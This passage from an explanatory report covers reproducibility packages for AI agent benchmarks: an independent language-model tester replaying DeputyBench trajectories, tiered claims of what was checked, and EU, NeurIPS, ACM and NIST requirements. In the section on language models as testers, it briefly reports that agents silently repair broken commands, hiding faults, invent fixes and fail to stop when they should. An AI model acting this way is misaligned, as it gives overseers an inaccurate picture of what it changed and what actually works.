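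A language model that had not helped build the benchmark tested the package in a clean container. It failed at the first step, cloning the repository. The package contained an incremental bundle, which holds only the changes since an earlier commit, and that commit was missing. This fault is easy to miss on a machine that already has the earlier commit.

Once the tester had the missing files, it replayed 108 reference trajectories from six sampled tasks. All of them matched the expected scores, the stored scores and the recorded numbers of tool calls and audit entries. It also recomputed 5,625 values from earlier results and found no mismatches. The tester logged 11 obstacles in the package or the environment, and Zhao and Lin acknowledge that it succeeded only with help.

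The matches are good evidence that the services and the scoring code work on another machine. They are weaker evidence for the benchmark's main results, because the reference trajectories are examples the team prepared, not runs by the models it evaluated. The test did not rerun any model. Scores can also match because the scoring code made the same mistake both times. In a separate test on 284 cases designed to expose mistakes, the scoring code was right on 266.

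Zhao and Lin later repaired the documented faults in version 2.0, which has a self-contained copy of the repository, locked dependencies, replay commands and checksums. An agent that had helped with the packaging checked the new version, but they rightly don't count this check as an independent test. The repaired package has therefore not yet passed the kind of test that exposed the original faults. No outsider could try it because it was still internal, with no final decision on its licence or on where to host the raw logs.

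### Language models as testers

In *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents*, Lin (2026) argues that researchers should now design their packages for AI agents, since people increasingly delegate reproduction to agents. He recommends small tools that each do one thing, because a single script meant to do everything tends to break. The retailer could follow this advice by providing one command for each operation in its manifest.

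An agent can fix a hard-coded file path or work through a long chain of dependencies without tiring. This helps someone who only wants the result, but it is a drawback when testing the package, because an agent that silently repairs a broken command hides the fault from the next person. Lin also warns that agents invent fixes, lose track of earlier information and don't always stop when they should.

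An agent can still be a useful tester for the retailer if the agent has to log every departure from the instructions, as DeputyBench's tester did with its 11 obstacles. An agent is convenient for repeating the test after each update. At least one person should also try the package before release, because a person is more likely to notice when an instruction makes no sense.

### Stating what someone has checked

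The package should also state which of these steps someone has tried. Solozobov does this by dividing the claim about his package into two tiers. Tier A, which he claims to support, covers checking the stored files' hashes and regenerating the paper's main tables from the stored classifications. Tier B means rerunning the classification software on the original traces. The package documents the commands for Tier B, but no automated check compares the new output with the old.

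The boundary is clear, but the missing check would probably have taken little time. The software is deterministic and takes less than ten seconds per example on a laptop, so rerunning all eight examples should take less than a minute and a half. The paper's introduction is less careful. It says that the package lets any reader repeat the classification independently, but Tier A leaves that part out.

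The retailer could publish a similar statement, again with invented results:

| Operation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute all tables | Checked | Outside tester, 8 July 2026, exact match |
| Rescore public trajectories | Checked on a sample | 60 of 450, two verdicts changed |
| Rerun public tasks | Checked on a sample | 20 of 90, one pass, 14 successes against an average of 15 |
| Run on a different type of processor | Documented, not checked | None |
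| Rerun confidential tasks | Impossible for outsiders | Requires a custodian |

The statement should also specify whether the tester was a person or a model, what help they received and which version they tested. If the retailer changes the package afterwards, the old results no longer apply to it, and the tester has to repeat at least the steps that the change could affect.

### Duties and advice

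No general rule requires the retailer to publish such a package. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and document their adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories for reproducible evaluations. Providers send this documentation mainly to regulators, so the public may never see a package.

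Academic venues set their own conditions. The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with questions about reproducibility and access to code and data, and they may answer "no" if they give a reason. The ACM offers separate optional badges for materials that reviewers have examined and run, materials in a public archive, and results that another team has reproduced. An internal package like DeputyBench's could not earn the badge for public materials, even if it ran well.

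The guidance on automated benchmark evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. A business that wants to buy the retailer's agent because of the 72% result could require an outside test before it pays. The contract should then specify the operations and the tolerances.
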